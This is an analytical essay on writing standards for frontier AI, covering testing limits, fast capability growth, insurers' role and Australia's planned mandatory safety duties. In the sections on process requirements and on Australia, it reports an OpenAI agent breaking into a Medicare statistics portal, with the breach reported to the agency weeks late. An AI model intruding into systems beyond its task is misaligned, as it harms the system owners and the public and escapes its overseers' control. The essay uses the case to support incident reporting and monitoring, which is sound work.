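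Roberts and Ziosi (2025) explored this problem in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* through 50 interviews with experts on AI standards. They chose people in different positions: some wrote standards at traditional bodies, some worked at competing organisations such as business consortia, and others used standards in government or industry. They included users because people who write standards have an interest in their own institutions producing more of them. A sample chosen for variety is good for finding the range of problems, but it cannot show how common each opinion is.

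The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help, but they described problems with adoption, participation, value judgements and how quickly the technology changes. The study covers only fairness in large language models, so its findings may not all apply to risks such as cyberattacks.

### Whether the property can be measured

Many older AI systems sort things into categories. If a system decides which job applicants to interview, an evaluator can count how many men and women it selects. An LLM produces text, and companies use the same model for many purposes. It might summarise one applicant's CV, draft a reference for another and give careers advice to a third, and a fair result in one task is weak evidence of fairness in the others. Roberts and Ziosi point out that committees wrote many existing standards with older systems in mind.

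Tests of frontier models have other limits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, finds that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. A test of the hardest task an agent can complete therefore doesn't show how often it will fail at an easier one. Evaluators can also run out of sufficiently difficult tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. In May 2026, it said its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

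*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) accepts that mature, shared methods are still emerging, but argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can give assessors stable evidence. For example, a developer could record the model version, the test tasks and the number of attempts so that an assessor could repeat the test. Repeating it would expose careless or selective reporting, but if the test measures the wrong thing, the assessor would get the same misleading result.

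How good a test has to be also depends on its use. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results when setting prices, much as cyber insurers can learn from hiring people to attack a customer's network. An insurer only needs to tell riskier customers from safer ones, and can correct the price at renewal. A committee that sets a pass mark, however, has to justify treating a model just above it as safe enough to release. Weak measurement is therefore a strong objection to pass marks, but much less of one to requiring developers to run tests and disclose the results.

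### How quickly a standard goes out of date

ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(36/4), or 512, during the development of a three-year standard. If models could complete a one-hour task when the project began, they could complete about 13 weeks of full-time work when the standard came out.

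This extrapolation is very uncertain, because a small change in the doubling time changes the result a lot. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. The table shows how much task length would grow at each rate. It includes five years because ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, though a committee can start a revision sooner.

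| Time | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |
| 60 months | 32,768 times | 380 times |

At the faster rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow in five years from one hour to about 16 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested models on tasks anywhere near that long, and shortages of money, chips or suitable training data could slow progress long before then. METR also counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, so a model that can manage a 13-week project by this measure may not be reliable enough to do one unsupervised. A model that can complete tasks 512 times as long is not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. But even the slower trend implies a large change in what models can do during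 one ordinary ISO project.

Requirements about process and reporting can remain useful despite this kind of change. A duty to report an incident within a set number of days makes sense whether models can work for an hour or a month. A maximum test score becomes outdated much faster, especially once developers train their models on similar questions.

Thresholds based on training computation can become outdated quickly too. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computation, and several commentators said the threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. Developers can also improve a model by letting it do more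 computation when it answers a question, which doesn't count towards the training total.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise uses training computation as an example of a measure that went wrong, and recommends that legislators and insurers make thresholds easy to change. But California used the same figure in SB 53, together with a revenue test. A computation threshold can still be an easy way to identify large developers, even if it is a poor measure of danger.

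Process requirements can also go out of date if their definitions are too narrow. In June 2026, an OpenAI model still in training broke into an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A rule requiring safety checks only before release would not yet have applied to it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the tension between setting objectives early and continually revising them is particularly pronounced in frontier AI.

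### Who should write the parts that change

Roberts and Ziosi propose that traditional standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, meaning established problems with agreed good practice. Newer organisations would handle "leading-edge" technical questions, such as how to test the latest models. For example, an ISO standard could require a developer to test for bias and act on the results, while a partner organisation published the test and updated it every few months. Possible partners include government AI safety institutes and MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks.

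Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. Newer organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as the IETF did when ISO's internet standards failed to catch on. But the internet standards were for compatibility, and AI developers have no comparable need for a common safety standard. Traditional bodies could instead use their fast-track procedures more. Roberts and Ziosi think these would still be too slow, and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the resulting standards.

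The division of labour is sensible, but it could move the most important decisions out of the committee, because whoever chooses the test largely decides how demanding the requirement is. If a standards body balanced the interests on its committee but left the test to a consortium of developers, that balance would affect only the general wording. The committee could keep the right to approve each new test, but that would bring back some of the delay. Partnerships with AI safety institutes would reduce the developers' conflict of interest, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

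Mueller and Yoo are more optimistic about private standards. They argue that people should compare standards with regulation as it exists, because no real institution is fast, expert and democratic all at once. In their view, standards do better than regulation in four respects:

- developers and users can choose among competing standards, so a bad one need not bind everyone;
- people who work with the technology help write the rules;
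- standards bodies can respond to new developments faster;
- standards can cross borders more easily than laws.

On speed, Mueller and Yoo point out that European officials spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have one purpose, and then had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. Engineers from the companies building a technology are less likely to be surprised by it. They also think competition between standards bodies keeps those bodies responsive. Tim Berners-Lee and others founded W3C after becoming frustrated with the IETF's slow pace. This is a favourable example of forum shopping, since it helped the web develop.

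Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards bodies can also move too early. In the 1980s, ISO planned a complete set of internet standards in advance, and the result was too complicated to be practical. They also accept that consulting more people makes a standard more legitimate but slower to write. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) takes a similar view. It cites the internet protocols and W3C as examples of fast, open standard-setting, but warns that speed alone does not make a standard credible.

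The argument works best for compatibility standards. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as a way to connect devices to local networks because users could notice its better range and speed. If two safety standards competed, developers might prefer the cheaper one, and the public would struggle to tell which was safer. Private standards can be written faster than legislation, but the record is mixed. W3C spent more than seven years on Do Not Track, and the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act came out almost two years after the Act entered into force.

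### A small number of developers

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Three companies should be able to agree more easily than hundreds, but each refusal would matter more. If the three had equal shares and one rejected a standard, the standard would not cover more than a quarter of deployments. A mistake in a shared standard would also spread widely. If all three used the same safety test and it missed a fault, customers could not avoid the fault by switching to another leading supplier.

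Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from traditional standards bodies, because they had no history of taking part and could sell their products without international standards. One interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Newcomers could also slow the work by reopening questions that others had nearly settled.

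Older technology companies, by contrast, had considerable influence. One interviewee said that large companies paid people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggled to find five. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to influence in a committee. Microsoft or IBM may have more experienced staff there than a company with a more capable model.

The interviews took place before June 2025, and developers have since become more active elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum supports the INCITS project, and OpenAI is helping to plan the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This shows that developers have some interest in standards and suggests that they prefer forums where they have more influence over the agenda, although antitrust law limits what they can agree to there.

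### Secrecy about methods

The IETF could publish every draft of TLS 1.3 and invite cryptographers to attack it. But frontier AI developers keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and detailed test results could help someone misuse a model. A committee may therefore have to write requirements for systems that most of its members cannot examine.

Governments can have security reasons to keep tests secret. A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. If a model crosses the threshold, the government asks participating developers for access up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which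 models meet it. Nobody outside has the access needed to catch a mistake. The NSA also supplied Dual EC, which NIST could not assess.

The article recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Some already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They could check a classified test without revealing it to attackers. This is a good reply to the claim that secrecy rules out independent review, though the public would still have to trust the assessors.

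Evaluators could also work inside the companies. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed giving them "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). They could then see failed tests and internal warnings that a company might leave out of a published report. Trout and colleagues suggest an anonymous incident database at NIST, modelled on NASA's for aviation safety, so that companies could learn from each other's accidents without finding out whose they were.

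### Value judgements in technical choices

Under the US "four-fifths" rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. For example, if an employer interviews half of its male applicants, it should interview at least 40% of its female applicants. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the UK. The two countries' laws define fairness differently, so an international committee cannot settle that disagreement by improving the test.

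Committees can avoid some of these disputes by staying general. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. But an accurate system can still be unfair. If a company has mostly hired men, a model that correctly predicts its next hires will favour men. When a document leaves out fairness, each developer decides what is fair, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers' choices may reflect the limited diversity of their staff or their interest in profit.

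Mueller and Yoo reply that a well-run standards process can give people with different values a structured place to negotiate. That argument is less convincing when those people can't attend, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that civil society groups, small businesses and countries in the Global South were underrepresented.

The problem may be smaller for the most severe risks. Few people think a model should help someone make a biological weapon, but many disagree about what counts as a fair hiring decision. The study's focus on fairness therefore probably makes value disputes look more common than they would be in a standard on catastrophic risk. Some would remain, because a developer that blocks more questions about viruses may stop more attackers but also hinder more vaccine researchers. Legislators could decide how to balance the two and leave the technical details to a committee,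 much as California defined the legal effect of a privacy signal before W3C had standardised it.

### Whether customers or insurers demand compliance

Roberts and Ziosi found that companies were starting to use ISO/IEC 42001, but that overall adoption of international AI standards was low. Their interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of competing documents and doubted the value of certifying an LLM that its developer keeps changing. Certification of the organisation would last longer but provide less information about the model.

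A supermarket chain can make a food producer seek certification if much of the producer's revenue comes from that chain. Frontier developers sell the same model to banks, hospitals, software firms and individuals, so few customers have that much power over them.

Insurers could combine the influence of many customers. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of business leaders in one survey wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI, and that about 60% in another had slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. They recommend that reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, encourage insurers to take standards into account and perhaps refuse cover to companies that don't meet them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the growth of this market.

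For now, most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary insurance policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. A company with such cover gains little from following a standard. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, which gives their customers a reason to look for AI cover and perhaps to accept conditions. But Trout and colleagues expect that the worst risks, such as a model causing the collapse of critical infrastructure, will need government support or special institutions. Ordinary insurance is therefore likely to give companies the least reason to follow standards on the risks that could do the most damage.

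### Australia's plan for mandatory standards

Australia's government intends to create that pressure by law. In July 2026, it announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, this replaced the government's earlier preference for voluntary standards. Despite their name, the standards would be legal duties rather than consensus documents like ISO's.

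Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The government already wanted mandatory rules, but the incident made reporting and outside evaluation more urgent.

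On 10 November, the government announced what it would require of frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
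- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. All six duties concern process, reporting or access, so they should go out of date fairly slowly. The sixth also lets the government update the details.

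Most of those details do not exist yet. The Australian government was still writing the legislation in November and plans to introduce it in 2027 (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). It has not said which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident, how large the penalties will be or how evaluators will protect trade secrets.

The wording of the reporting duty alone could make a large difference to how soon incidents are reported. If companies had to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 15 August, almost four weeks before it did. That would still have been eight weeks after the breach, because OpenAI took so long to discover it. The deadline would work much better if companies also had to monitor agents while they are running.

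Even an unfinished law can change what companies want from a standard. A developer that faces penalties for not reporting incidents has a reason to help write a clear definition of an incident. The parliamentary committee also suggested that companies training models abroad could meet the evaluation requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. If the government agrees, a test that the network recognises could save a developer from separate evaluations in several countries.

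The government's review of the Medicare incident also recommended considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. If that offence existed, a company might want a recognised standard as evidence that its steps were reasonable. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. He was apologising for the breach, and nobody had yet proposed a deadline or a penalty, so his support is only modest evidence that OpenAI would accept a strict rule.

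Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents or reporting borderline ones. The committee therefore wants to stop regulators from using the information in a company's report to penalise it, while leaving them free to investigate independently. The November announcement did not mention this protection, although the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore it.

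A developer that dislikes the final law could keep its models out of Australia. It would lose less by doing so than by leaving the EU or the United States, so Australia has limited power to set terms alone. OpenAI would have more to lose than most, because it is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. The committee wants to use such investment as leverage by requiring companies that train models in Australia to give Australian security agencies early access to those models.
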